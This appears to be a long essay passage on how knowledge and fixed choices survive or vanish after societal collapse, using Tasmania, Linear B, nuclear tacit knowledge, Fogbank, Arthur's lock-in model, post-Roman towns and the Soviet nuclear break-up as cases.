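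In Tasmania, it is hard to tell a lost tool from one that never existed. Henrich lists things that the Tasmanians had "likely lost, or never developed", but there is evidence of loss for only some of them, such as the bone tools. He allows that the Tasmanians may never have fished, because one archaeologist thinks that the old fish bones came from the stomachs of seals. Henrich replies that his argument holds either way, since it would be just as puzzling if people on such a rich coast had never developed fishing. That is a fair defence of his general model, but the case for a technological collapse in Tasmania weakens with each item that turns out never to have been developed there.

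Comparisons between living societies have had mixed results. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) found that, among 40 nonindustrial farming and herding peoples, larger populations had more tools and more complicated ones, even after allowing for the risk of running out of food. Studies of hunter-gatherers have mostly found no such link. Defenders of the model can reply that a census of one people is the wrong number, because hunter-gatherers also learn from their neighbours, and Henrich had defined N to include this. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, since nobody knows the true N for most past societies.

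The farming societies are the better guide, because the survivors of a modern collapse would have to farm. In those societies, it seems likely that skills are lost when fewer people are in contact with each other, although nobody can say with confidence how many people it takes to keep them.

### Linear B

Greece lost writing too fast for a gradual build-up of copying errors to explain it. Linear B, the script of the Mycenaean palaces, had around 90 signs for syllables, plus others for goods such as wool and oil. Schoolchildren in many countries learn more signs than that. Scholars who have sorted the clay tablets by handwriting count roughly a hundred writers at Knossos, the largest archive, and a few dozen at Pylos.

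By Henrich's formula, 50 learners can maintain only a fairly easy skill, one for which the average loss in copying is less than about 4.5 times the spread in learners' results. Yet the palaces kept Linear B in use for some two centuries. Training probably explains this, because a pupil whose teacher corrects every mistake copies far more accurately than someone who only watches. A few dozen people can maintain a skill as long as an institution supports them to work and teach.

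People seem to have used Linear B for little besides palace accounts, since no letters, laws or poems in the script have been found. Once the palaces had burned, nobody needed a count of the king's sheep, so nobody employed a clerk to make one or to train a successor. Greece then went without writing for around four centuries, until Greeks adapted the Phoenician alphabet. Nobody could read the old Linear B tablets again until Michael Ventris, an English architect, deciphered the script in 1952.

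On Cyprus, a related script survived the same troubled period, and Greek speakers there later used it for gravestones and religious dedications. Writing on Cyprus may have been less likely to be lost because it had more than one use, although there is little evidence from the centuries in between.

If a collapse closed the only employer of a group of specialists, their skill could be lost through lack of practice, however many of them were still alive when it closed. Automation can have a similar effect without a collapse, by giving people no reason to practise.

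### Whether people could forget how to build nuclear weapons

The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that modern science is also vulnerable to this kind of loss, even though scientists publish. They distinguish tacit knowledge from explicit knowledge, which they define as information that people can put into words or symbols, and so store and copy without meeting each other (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*). The physics of a nuclear explosion is largely explicit, but designing a working weapon also takes judgement that designers learn from each other and from experience.

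The founders of the American bomb project underestimated the work of designing a bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi recount in The Independent that the physicists at first expected the hard part to be producing enough plutonium or enriched uranium. Edward Teller recalled that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, advised him not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had not taken seriously.

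Later bomb programmes fit the argument fairly well. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but did not test its own until 1949. Britain had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and still took until 1952. But shortages of uranium and plutonium also held both countries back, so it is unclear how much of the delay came from a lack of tacit knowledge.

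MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if all design work stopped and the designers died without training successors, nuclear weapons would in an important sense have been uninvented. They call this sense "qualified" because a later generation could build the weapons again, though it would have to reinvent much of the technology instead of copying it. Some advocates of disarmament have taken up the idea. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, for example, includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the ways to make disarmament hard to reverse.

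A secret American experiment in the 1960s suggests how much people can do with explicit knowledge. The Livermore laboratory in California asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the aim was to find out whether such people could produce a credible design, and they did. This is evidence against the claim that the basic design could not be recovered without the old designers. But the physicists worked on paper, inside a weapons laboratory, and never had to make or assemble any parts.

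They also knew from the start that a bomb could work, which the first designers did not. This kind of knowledge survives easily because it fits into one sentence and anybody can understand it. It could survive a collapse in a school textbook or in the memories of people who never worked in a laboratory. It is also useful, since a ruler is more willing to fund a long project that somebody has already completed.

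People can know that something is possible and still be far from able to do it. Henrich describes the Torres Islands in the Pacific, whose first settlers must have arrived in seaworthy canoes. By the early twentieth century the islanders had only bamboo rafts, which were too flimsy for travel beyond the island group and useless for fishing. The islands had suitable raw materials, and the islanders can hardly have doubted that better boats were possible, since their ancestors had come by sea. People on the neighbouring Banks Islands had also lost the craft. By the mid-nineteenth century they were slowly recovering it, but their new canoes were still cruder than the old ones.

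### Fogbank

Fogbank is a classified material in the W76, an American submarine-launched warhead. The government made it in the 1980s, stopped in the early 1990s and dismantled the plant. In 2000 it began a programme to refurbish the warheads and needed more Fogbank. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the auditors of the American Congress, found that the agency in charge, the NNSA, had kept few records of the process, and that almost all the staff who understood production had retired or left. In the decade or so since production stopped, retirement alone would have removed only about a quarter of a workforce spread evenly between the ages of 25 and 65, but people whose work has ended also find other jobs.

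The NNSA knew this was one of the programme's biggest risks. It planned a new plant, small trial batches in a surviving pilot plant, and research on a substitute. However, the new plant opened about a year late, money for the pilot plant ran out for a time, and the agency dropped the substitute because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. The agency had already learned from an earlier warhead programme that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

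In March 2007, the agency found problems with its final batches of Fogbank. An urgent effort failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead came in September 2008, a year late. GAO puts the extra cost at $69 million, of which $22 million went to solving the production problems, $23 million to developing the substitute after all, and $24 million to keeping the assembly plant and its technicians ready while they waited.

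The NNSA denies that it ever lost the recipe. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it blames its trouble making the material on the ordinary difficulty of starting a complex process from scratch, made worse by retirements. The auditors and the agency may mean different things by "knowledge". An organisation can have the recipe in its files and still be unable to produce the material, and on either account the NNSA was in that position in 2007.

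The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* quotes a Los Alamos journal article on how staff used historical records to reconstruct the process for making Fogbank. According to the article, the bad batches occurred because modern suppliers cleaned one ingredient more thoroughly than the old suppliers had. This removed a chemical that left a necessary impurity in the finished material. The original makers apparently did not know that the impurity mattered. If so, even perfect records of what they knew would have left this out, and interviewing all of them might not have revealed it either.

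Good records do help. Workers at the Rocky Flats plant, now closed, made thousands of plutonium cores for nuclear weapons and documented each process in detail. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) reports that these documents still guide its work. But Los Alamos has specialists who can interpret them, and the survivors of a collapse might not have anyone who can.

Fogbank was a single material, yet one of the world's richest states needed about eight years to relearn how to make it properly. Advanced products depend on many such skills, spread across many firms, and production can stop if any one of them is lost. Suppose a product needs 50 separate skills, each with a 98% chance of surviving a generation of disorder. If those chances are independent, the chance that all 50 survive is about 36%.

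Henrich's formula gives a rough estimate of 11,000 specialists to keep all 50 skills, if each skill were as easy as the simple one in the table and nobody practised two of them. If nine in ten workers had to farm, as in many preindustrial societies, supporting those specialists would take a working population of more than 110,000, all in regular contact. If the skills were as hard as the complex one in the table, the working population would have to be over two million.

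## When a collapse reopens choices that had become fixed

A collapse can free a society from a technology that people kept mainly because everybody else had it. But destruction alone rarely does this, because the survivors of most disasters rebuild what they had before.

### How a choice becomes fixed

*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) gives the standard economic model of lock-in. An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), sets out the case of two technologies in detail.

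Users arrive one at a time, each with a worn-out machine to replace. Each picks technology A or technology B and keeps it for good. Half of them have some reason of their own to prefer A, half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. Both technologies also have increasing returns, so for someone who prefers B, the values are

value of A = a + s × (number of A users)

value of B = b + s × (number of B users)

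where b is larger than a, and s is the gain from each fellow adopter. This person picks A anyway once

A's lead in users > (b − a)/s

Suppose someone prefers technology B to A by 20 units and gains 0.5 units for each other user of the technology she picks. She will pick A once it leads by more than 20/0.5 = 40 users. People who prefer A would pick it anyway, so from then on everybody chooses A and its lead can only grow.

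Luck decides which technology wins. Each new user raises or lowers A's lead over B by one, as in a series of coin tosses, until one technology is far enough ahead to win. If A's supporters are as attached to A as B's are to B, each technology has an even chance, and by the usual formula for such a random walk, it takes about 1,700 users on average for one to win. Arthur points out that the winner need not be the better technology, since a lucky start can be enough.

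Now suppose A has 1,000 users and B has 200. If A passed the threshold at 241 users, the next 759 people all chose A, although about half of them naturally preferred B. Arthur also finds that ordinary taxes and subsidies do little against lock-in. With a lead of 800 users, A is worth 380 units more than B (800 × 0.5, less 20) even to somebody who prefers B, so a government would have to pay each such person more than 380 units to choose B.

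### What a shock does to the lead

Nobody in Arthur's model gives up a technology, so it needs an extension to cover a collapse. Suppose a disaster removes the same proportion of each technology's users, and newcomers then choose by the same rule as before.

| Users who remain | A | B | A's lead | Choice of a newcomer who prefers B | Payment needed to make B as attractive to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
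| 100% | 1,000 | 200 | 800 | A | 380 |
| 50% | 500 | 100 | 400 | A | 180 |
| 10% | 100 | 20 | 80 | A | 20 |
| 5% | 50 | 10 | 40 | either | 0 |
| 2.5% | 25 | 5 | 20 | B | 0 |

Halving both groups changes nobody's choice. A disaster that removes 90% of users still leaves A 80 users ahead, twice the threshold. People who prefer B start choosing it again only when fewer than 5% of users remain. Destruction alone does not release a society from an old choice, because a disaster that hits both technologies also removes most users of the alternative.

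A partial collapse could still make a deliberate switch cheaper. Halving the number of users cuts the payment needed from 380 to 180, which might make the switch possible if anyone still had the money.

Even when the choice reopens, the old technology, A, has an advantage. With 25 users against 5, A is still 20 ahead, and its chance of winning again is about three in four by the random-walk formula.

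The shock can be less severe if it falls on A alone, since A would then have to lose a little over 76% of its users rather than 95%. Cuba's fuel shortages were closer to this kind of shock because they stopped tractors but not oxen.

All these figures assume that what matters is the number of people who still use a technology. For many technologies this is wrong, usually in a way that makes the old choice harder to escape:

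- Some increasing returns come from experience. Arthur's example is supersonic aircraft, which improved rapidly once designers could learn from aircraft in flight. That experience goes into the designs. A disaster that grounded every aircraft would not remove it, as long as the drawings and enough of the engineers survived.
- Sometimes the share of users matters, not the number. Arthur describes an island where cars have just arrived and drivers have to settle on a side of the road. A driver there cares what proportion of oncoming cars keep to the same side. A has five-sixths of the users in every row of the table, so on such an island none of these disasters would give anyone a reason to change sides.
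- Some of the users may be out of the disaster's reach. As an encyclopedia entry on *path dependence* explains, a railway finds a track gauge more valuable when more connecting railways use it. If one country's railways fell into ruin while its neighbours' trains kept running, it would probably rebuild on the old gauge.

Reopening a choice between larger networks also takes a deeper shock. If A had a million users and B had 200,000, the choice would reopen only if fewer than one user in 20,000 remained. This figure probably exaggerates the difficulty, because the millionth user of a real technology seldom adds as much value as the hundredth.

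### Roman towns in Britain and France

The closest thing to a natural experiment concerns where people build towns. Like Arthur's technologies, a town attracts people largely because others have already chosen it. People may therefore stay in a badly placed town even when a better site is empty.

*Resetting the Urban Network* (Michaels and Rauch, 2014), a draft of an article later published in the Economic Journal, compares what happened to Roman towns in Britain and France. The towns had been fairly similar under Roman rule. When Britain's economy collapsed in the fifth century, its towns emptied. The draft cites an estimate that the number of occupied rooms in private buildings in 16 major towns fell by about 90% between the early fourth century and the early fifth, and to zero by the middle of the fifth. Britain then had no working towns until about 600. In France, many towns shrank but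 survived under the Franks, who took over most of the country.

Michaels and Rauch consider three patterns that later towns could have followed. If the best sites never changed, medieval towns in both countries should have stood where Roman ones did. If the best sites changed and towns moved easily, medieval towns in both countries should have been elsewhere. But if an existing town holds people in place after its site has lost its advantages, French towns should have stayed and British ones moved.

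They divided Britain south of Hadrian's Wall and all of France into about 700,000 one-kilometre squares, and marked 74 Roman towns in Britain and 167 in France. For each later period, they calculated how likely a Roman town site was to have a later town within 5 km, and divided this by the same probability for squares without a Roman town. This corrects for differences in town density between the countries and over time, because a Roman site is more likely to have a later town nearby by chance where towns are denser.

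The results fit the third pattern. By their estimates, about 29% of the Roman sites in France had a town of at least 5,000 people nearby in 1200, compared with about 8% of those in Britain. For other squares, the figure was just under 1% in both countries. In France, a Roman site was therefore about 33 times as likely as another square to be near a town, while in Britain it was about 11 times as likely. When they used bishops' seats, mints or other population thresholds for the years 700 to 1700, the British ratio was generally about a third of the French one.

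The new British towns tended to be closer to water. Michaels and Rauch (2016), in *Online Appendix for Resetting the Urban Network*, count a town as having coastal access if it was within 5 km of the sea or of a navigable river that reaches it. In Britain, half of the Roman towns had such access, compared with 78% of the towns with at least 1,000 people in 1086–1200. In France, the share rose only from 51% to 55%.

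Water transport had become more important in the meantime. The Roman army needed good roads, and many Roman towns grew up along them. By the Middle Ages the roads were worse, and Norse shipbuilders had developed seagoing vessels shallow enough to sail up rivers. Michaels and Rauch cite estimates suggesting that river transport was about six times cheaper than land transport in Roman times, and could be more than ten times cheaper in England around 1300. They admit that such comparisons are imprecise.

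They also try to estimate how much less French towns grew because they stayed on their old sites. In both countries, towns with coastal access in 1200 grew almost 10% faster per century over the next 600 years than towns without it. They calculate that if every French town with at least 5,000 people in 1200 had had coastal access, the combined population of those towns would have been 23–29% larger in 1800. For Britain, the gain would have been only 2–6%. Giving access only to the French towns less than 25 km from a suitable site would have added 10–12%.

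### How far the Roman evidence goes

There is strong evidence that British towns moved more than French ones. The result holds when Michaels and Rauch compare Britain only with northern France, and when they change the definition of a Roman town or the distance within which a town counts as having stayed in place. Towns stayed in place to a similar degree in both countries from the Iron Age to the Roman period and from 1200 to 1700, so British towns were not always more likely to move.

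One of Michaels and Rauch's checks is less conclusive. Because the Romans might have chosen sites differently in the two countries, this check uses Iron Age settlements to predict where Roman towns would be. The estimates still point in the same direction, but the difference between the countries is significant in only 7 of 12 comparisons.

The harm to France is much less certain. Michaels and Rauch say their growth estimates may not be causal, because people did not place towns at random and places with good harbours may have had other advantages.

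It is also unclear how much of the difference came from the emptying of British towns, because this is effectively a comparison of two countries that differed in other ways after 450. The Church, for example, lost its organisation in Britain but kept it in France. Bishops there often governed their towns and served the surrounding countryside, and they and their followers bought goods. Michaels and Rauch find that French Roman towns with a bishop in the fourth century were the most likely to last. Those without a bishop survived about as rarely as British towns did, at least until the Industrial Revolution. Bishops may have settled in the towns with the best prospects. But if their presence caused the towns to last, a town's survival depended more on having an institution that gave people a reason to keep coming than on its walls and houses.

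The collapse only partly freed Britain from its Roman town sites. These sites were still several times as likely as other places to be near a later town, partly because some Roman roads and walls were still usable. In London, for example, a trading settlement grew up around 600 a few kilometres outside the empty Roman city, and its people moved inside the old walls after Viking raids in the ninth century.

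### Japanese cities after the bombing

The bombing of Japan in the Second World War had the opposite result. *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (Davis and Weinstein, 2002) used it to test whether a large shock permanently changes the relative sizes of cities, and found that bombed cities returned to roughly their former places in the size ranking. *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* (Davis and Weinstein, 2004) examined eight manufacturing industries in 114 Japanese cities and reports that a city typically recovered its population, its share of national manufacturing and even the particular industries it had before.

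Davis and Weinstein conclude that fixed features of the land determine which regions are densely populated, while increasing returns help to determine how much denser those regions are than others. If increasing returns had been the main thing holding cities in place, a shock as large as the bombing might have moved some of them permanently. If they are right, Japan was never stuck with badly located cities that the bombing could have given it a chance to move.

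Michaels and Rauch doubt that geography is the whole explanation. People may also return to a bombed modern city because they still own land there, the railways still run to it, or it is still culturally important. In post-Roman Britain, nobody upheld the old property rights, and there was no national government to organise rebuilding.

A more detailed study of Hiroshima, *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, supports their doubts. It uses records of population, employment and destruction for individual city blocks, from before and soon after the atomic bomb. Within five years the destroyed centre was again the city's main economic hub, and the natural advantages that the study could measure do not explain why. Land ownership could be part of the reason. People may also have reopened shops there because they expected everybody else to return. In that case, the old choice of centre persisted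 even though nearly everything built there had been destroyed.

The model in Arthur's 1989 article suggests why this could happen. Arthur finds that people's expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in worse. A technology or city that has almost no users or residents for a time after a disaster can therefore still attract new ones, if they believe the earlier ones will return.

### Germany's main airport

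A fixed choice can also change without a general collapse, if something blocks the old option for long enough. Before the Second World War, Germany's main air hub was in Berlin. After the Allies divided the country, West Berlin was surrounded by East German territory, and Frankfurt became the hub. Reunification in 1990 removed the obstacle, but the hub stayed in Frankfurt. *History and Industry Location* (Redding, Sturm and Wolf, 2011) treats this as evidence of lock-in.

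The move was probably easier because air travel was still a small industry. In Arthur's terms, Berlin's lead was small in absolute numbers, even if its share of the traffic was large. Most of the growth in flying came afterwards and went to Frankfurt, so by 1990 a return to Berlin would have meant moving far more routes, staff and connecting passengers than the original move did.

Frankfurt may simply be a good place for an airport. Michaels and Rauch read the German study as showing that the new location is no worse than the alternatives. The case is decent evidence that a long interruption can change an established choice and that the new choice can then become fixed, but it doesn't show that Germany loses anything by keeping its hub there.

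### When a shock unlocks a choice

These cases are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest four conditions that make a society more likely to choose again.

A collapse reopens fixed choices only if it does severe damage across the whole network that people belong to. Bombs destroyed large parts of many Japanese cities, but their residents still had working railways, banks and customers elsewhere in the country. In Britain every town failed, so none was left to help restore the others.

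To reopen these choices, a collapse also has to last. British towns were empty for about 150 years and Germany was divided for about 40, but central Hiroshima recovered within five. Over a few years, people keep their title deeds, their skills and their expectation that things will return to normal. After several generations, hardly anybody has a personal reason to restore the old arrangement. In Michaels and Rauch's model, a town that fails for a single period always reappears on the best site, so the model leaves out the effect of a collapse's length.

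The third condition is the loss of the institutions that would coordinate rebuilding. Bishops seem to have coordinated it in France, as the national government did in Japan. But West Germany had a working government and still moved its hub, so this condition is probably not essential when something else rules out the old option. Institutions can also help people leave a bad choice. Michaels and Rauch note that townspeople who could coordinate would all move to the better site together. Sweden's government switched the country's traffic from the left side of the road to the right on a single day in 1967. A collapse that destroys such institutions therefore removes both one of the main obstacles to change and the most reliable way to change deliberately.

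Finally, people need an alternative they can start using with the means they have left. Medieval traders could settle beside a river without help, and Frankfurt already had an airport. The QWERTY keyboard would be harder to replace. After a collapse, people who wanted to type would find QWERTY keyboards in abandoned offices, and those able to teach them would have learned on the same layout. Survivors would have little reason to design another until the old machines had worn out and most of the old typists had died.

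## Nuclear weapons and automatic command systems after the Soviet break-up

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, its long-range nuclear weapons were in four of the new states. Three of those states, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, had none left by the end of 1996, even though nuclear weapons ought to be harder to give up than a town site, because a state that disarms before its rivals may be at their mercy. Russia kept its weapons and Perimeter, a partly automatic system for ordering a nuclear counter-attack if the country's leaders were dead.

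The Soviet break-up was a fairly mild collapse. A superpower's central government disappeared and the economies of the successor states shrank for years, but the republics already had their own ministries and soon had armies.

### What the three states inherited

The Soviet Union left behind some 30,000 nuclear warheads, according to *The Disintegration of the USSR and the Fate of the Soviet Nuclear Arsenal* (Pifer, Sinovets and colleagues, 2025), a forum on Mariana Budjeryn's history of Ukraine's disarmament. Moscow brought all the tactical weapons, the smaller ones meant for battlefields, back to Russia in the first half of 1992, but the long-range weapons took longer. The counts below come from *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer, 2011), an account by an American diplomat who took part in the talks.

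| State | Long-range missiles | Warheads they could carry | Heavy bombers | Joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belarus | 81 | 81 | 0 | 1993 |
| Kazakhstan | 104 | up to 1,040 | 40 | February 1994 |
| Ukraine | 176 | 1,240 | 44 | December 1994 |

With the bombers' weapons included, Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range warheads, more than Britain, France and China combined.

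Ukraine could not launch the nuclear missiles on its territory. Only the Russian president had the briefcase and the code that activated the launch system. Ukraine's president, Leonid Kravchuk, asked his specialists for a button that would block a launch, but they could not make one. Instead, he and the general commanding the missiles shared a spoken code. The general was to refuse any order from Moscow that came without the code, but Kravchuk had only his loyalty to rely on.

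Ukrainian troops also guarded the stored warheads, a fact American officials learned only in autumn 1993, from an offhand remark. Russian officers trusted the guards, many of whom they had served with, but had still removed the firing devices from those warheads. Kyiv could probably have stopped a launch but had no means of ordering one. American officials thought Ukraine might have the technical ability to change that.

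Kravchuk had even less control over the tactical weapons. In March 1992 he halted their transfer to Russia. In Pifer and colleagues' forum, Polina Sinovets writes that Ukraine's defence ministry, then still under heavy Russian influence, resumed the transfer without the consent of the country's civilian leaders. On a visit to Washington that May, Kravchuk told reporters about half of the weapons had gone. The next day he said all of them had, except those of the disputed Black Sea Fleet.

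### The cost of keeping them

Pifer reports that senior missile officers met Ukrainian officials for a day shortly after independence to work out what an independent nuclear force would require. They concluded that the warheads needed delicate handling and would last no more than 10 to 15 years. Ukraine had no test site and no data from Soviet tests, so it could not be confident that ageing warheads would work. It would also have to make tritium, a form of hydrogen that boosts the explosion, because half of a warhead's supply decays about every 12 years. All this would cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions.

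Ukraine's factories had built the newest of the missiles on its soil, and its engineers knew how to maintain them. But Ukraine could not enrich uranium or separate plutonium, so it could not replace the warheads. Budjeryn thinks Ukraine knew how to build the necessary plants but lacked the money. Like the Cuban farmers who had tractors but no diesel, Ukraine had working equipment that depended on supplies from elsewhere.

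### The bargain

Ukraine's government accepted fairly early that it would give up the weapons, but wanted something in return. A deal with Russia in September 1993 failed almost immediately. The United States then joined the talks, and the three presidents signed an agreement in Moscow on 14 January 1994.

Ukraine agreed to send its long-range warheads to Russia for dismantling. Russia would compensate Ukraine for their uranium with fuel for its nuclear power stations, starting with 100 tons of low-enriched uranium for the first 200 warheads. The United States advanced Russia $60 million to start the fuel deliveries and promised Ukraine at least $175 million for destroying missiles, silos and bombers. Russia agreed to write off $400–520 million of Ukraine's debts as payment for the tactical weapons.

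The last part of the bargain was the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, in which Russia, the United States and Britain gave Ukraine security assurances. The Americans had insisted on the word "assurance" rather than the stronger "guarantee". Because Ukrainian and Russian use one word for both, the Americans read a statement into the negotiating record to make clear that the weaker meaning applied. The last two trains of warheads left Ukraine on 31 May 1996. Russia broke its commitments when it seized Crimea in 2014, and again when it invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022.

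### How much was due to the breakdown

The breakdown largely explains why the three states could not easily keep the weapons. It left them with missiles whose launch codes, test data and warhead factories were in another country, and it made them poor enough for a few hundred million dollars to matter. But Ukraine's parliament had declared in July 1990, while the Soviet Union still existed, that the republic would not accept, produce or acquire nuclear weapons, in large part because of the Chornobyl reactor disaster of 1986.

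Negotiations seem mainly to have settled the timing of disarmament and the compensation for it. Belarus and Kazakhstan reached agreement with Moscow fairly quickly, and Robin Möser argues in the same forum that Ukraine's leaders were never in doubt about whether to disarm, only about how. Outside pressure narrowed their options further. According to The Strategy Bridge's *Reviewing Inheriting the Bomb*, Budjeryn calls the Non-Proliferation Treaty "too comprehensive a regime" for a new state to challenge.

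Still, the talks could have failed. In November 1993 Ukraine's parliament approved the disarmament treaty on terms that would have eliminated only 42% of the warheads. If those terms had stood, Ukraine would have had several years before the remaining weapons wore out, perhaps long enough to gain control of their launch. Pifer thinks the outcome could well have been different if anyone in Kyiv had seriously expected Russia to invade. *Ukrainian Nuclear Disarmament* (Shaw, 2023), a review of Budjeryn's book, concludes from it that nuclear decisions have several causes, which fits this case better than either breakdown or diplomacy alone.

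The disarmament also depended on the breakdown being limited. Russia still had an industry that could dismantle warheads, and the United States had money to spend on the problem. In a wider collapse, a state in Ukraine's position might have had nobody to pay it and nowhere to send the weapons. The weapons would then have stayed in their silos and bunkers, becoming less reliable and perhaps less safe.

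### Scientists and uranium

The Soviet collapse moved weapons into Russia but did not end Russia's ability to make more. Russia still has over 4,000 warheads for its forces. In the late 1990s it also took a number of missiles and bombers from Ukraine in exchange for cancelling debts, and some of these went back into service.

Western governments feared that unpaid weapons scientists would sell their skills abroad. In 1992 the United States, Japan, the European Community and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center in Moscow, which from 1994 paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. A similar centre opened in Kyiv. In October 1996 Vladimir Nechai, the director of one of Russia's two main weapons design laboratories, killed himself after months of being unable to pay his staff.

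These grants made knowledge less likely to spread, but they also helped to preserve it. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that design skill dies out when designers leave no successors. If so, paying designers to stay in their old institutes makes the skill less likely to be lost.

Other programmes dealt with the uranium and plutonium. The American programme named after Senators Nunn and Lugar began with $400 million in 1991 and paid for much of the dismantling. In 1994 the United States flew about 600 kg of highly enriched uranium out of a poorly protected plant in Kazakhstan. Under an agreement of February 1993, Russia diluted 500 tons of weapons uranium and sold it to the United States as reactor fuel, finishing in 2013. That is enough for 20,000 warheads at the commonly assumed figure of about 25 kg each. The dilution is among the hardest of the post-break-up reversals to undo, because the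 uranium would have to be enriched again before it could be used in weapons.

### Perimeter

The Soviet Union developed Perimeter because its planners worried that an American strike could kill the country's leaders before they ordered a response. The government gave the work to the Yuzhnoye design bureau in Ukraine in 1974, according to Missilery.info, an enthusiasts' site, and tested the system in 1984.

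Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, describes how Perimeter fits into the chain of command. In peacetime, Russian nuclear forces are physically unable to carry out a launch order. If the leaders think an attack may be under way, they can send a preliminary command, which connects the system but launches nothing. The preliminary command also allows a reserve command post to issue the launch order later, if the post confirms that nuclear weapons have exploded and that it has lost both the leadership and the General Staff's main command centre. Perimeter's command missiles can then carry the order to individual silos, bypassing every headquarters in between.

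It is unknown how much the officers at the reserve post decide for themselves. Podvig uses "Dead Hand" for an arrangement in which the post would issue the order automatically once the conditions were met. Soviet officials discussed this in the 1980s, but he finds that it lacked support among the leaders and that Perimeter never operated that way. David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009) likewise describes a system that leaders had to switch on and that left the last decision to officers in a bunker. Press reports, such as one in The Moscow Times (2020), often use both names for a machine that fires by itself.

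Hoffman and Podvig both rely heavily on Valery Yarynich, a Soviet missile officer who worked on nuclear communications and published a book about them in 2003. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had used separate sources, though Podvig also cites Soviet documents.

The evidence that Perimeter is still in use is weaker. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost if You Keep it a Secret!* (2009) cites a magazine article from that year which said that it was. Viktor Yesin, a retired general who helped to run the missile forces from 1994 to 1996, said in an interview that the system was working and had been improved, but Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* points out that it isn't clear what he meant by either claim. Yesin was in a position to know, at least about the 1990s.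 But such statements would be useful to Russia even if they were false, because it benefits if its rivals believe that killing its leaders would not prevent retaliation. Perimeter probably survived the break-up in some form, though nobody outside the Russian command can say in what condition.

### Radars, satellites and unpaid officers

The equipment that warned of an attack fared worse. According to *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002), five of the eight sites with working early-warning radars in 1991 were in what became foreign countries: two in Ukraine and one each in Latvia, Kazakhstan and Azerbaijan. Russia could go on using them only if the new governments agreed. Latvia agreed only temporarily. It had a nearly finished replacement radar at Skrunda demolished in May 1995, and the old one closed in August 1998. The closure left a gap over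 the North Atlantic, which a radar near Moscow covered only partly and with less warning.

Satellites were also nearing the end of their lives, according to *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019). *Strategic Command and Control*, a page by the Federation of American Scientists, reports that in January 1997 the defence minister, Igor Rodionov, warned President Yeltsin in a letter that the command bunkers and warning network were in serious disrepair, and that nobody could guarantee any longer that the controls over Russia's nuclear forces would work. Rodionov was seeking a bigger budget, so he had reason to exaggerate, but the radar closures are undisputed.

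Officers also went months without pay in the 1990s, and many took second jobs. Their training is unlikely to have improved, though the evidence is mostly anecdotal.

Decaying sensors make false alarms harder to identify, because people use one sensor to check another. In September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that several missiles were rising from the United States. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, looked for visual confirmation, decided that the alarm was false and told his superiors. An officer with fewer working satellites, or with no radar covering the relevant direction, has less evidence for judging whether an alarm is false.

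Podvig nonetheless thinks the decline was very unlikely to make a mistaken launch more likely. The Soviet Union never had complete coverage and never planned to rely on it. Its commanders wanted to detect a massive attack, which the reduced system could still do. This is a good argument about the 1990s, but it may be weaker now because since 2020 Russian doctrine has explicitly mentioned using nuclear weapons in response to reliable data that missiles are on their way. Podvig suspects that this is partly meant to keep attackers uncertain and that the basic procedures have not changed.

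### The Norwegian rocket

On 25 January 1995, scientists in Norway launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia in advance, but the message never reached the radar crews, and the rocket looked to them like a missile from an American submarine. According to FAS, Yeltsin and others tracked it on the terminals in their nuclear briefcases, and the strategic forces received a signal to raise their readiness. The Russians realised their mistake after about eight minutes, perhaps two minutes before the deadline for a decision.

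Russian officials later said that the West had exaggerated the incident. Podvig's description of the procedures partly supports this view. The warning system distinguishes a single target from a massive launch, and Soviet leaders might not have retaliated even for a single nuclear explosion, presumably taking it for an accident. An alarm could have led them to send the preliminary command, but they would then normally have waited for explosions on Russian soil. By this account, Russia could still have retaliated after the two-minute deadline.

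Those who take the incident more seriously reply that one missile could be the start of an attack, exploding high up to blind the radars before the rest arrive. They also fairly point out that written procedures don't determine what a frightened president would do. But the sceptics seem closer to the truth about how near Russia came to launching. The incident is also poor evidence of failing sensors, because the radar detected a real rocket. The failure was that a message didn't get from one office to another, the kind of routine work that suffers when an organisation is short of money and staff.

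### Why the automatic part lasted better

The break-up left the outlying republics without nuclear weapons and weakened the staff and sensors that supervised Perimeter, the automatic command system, but Perimeter itself stayed in place in Russia. Geography is part of the reason. Warning radars work best near a border, and when the border moved, Russia lost control of the land they stood on, but it could keep running Perimeter without a neighbour's permission. Money is probably another reason. A standby system can be neglected for some years without anyone noticing, whereas a failed satellite leaves a visible gap in coverage and officers have to be paid every month.

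Russia later repaired much of the damage. It built new radars on its own territory, and as of January 2026 it may have had four working satellites of a new type, according to *Early warning*, a page of Podvig's Russian Nuclear Forces Project. Four satellites are enough to watch every likely launch area, though reliable detection would probably require ten.

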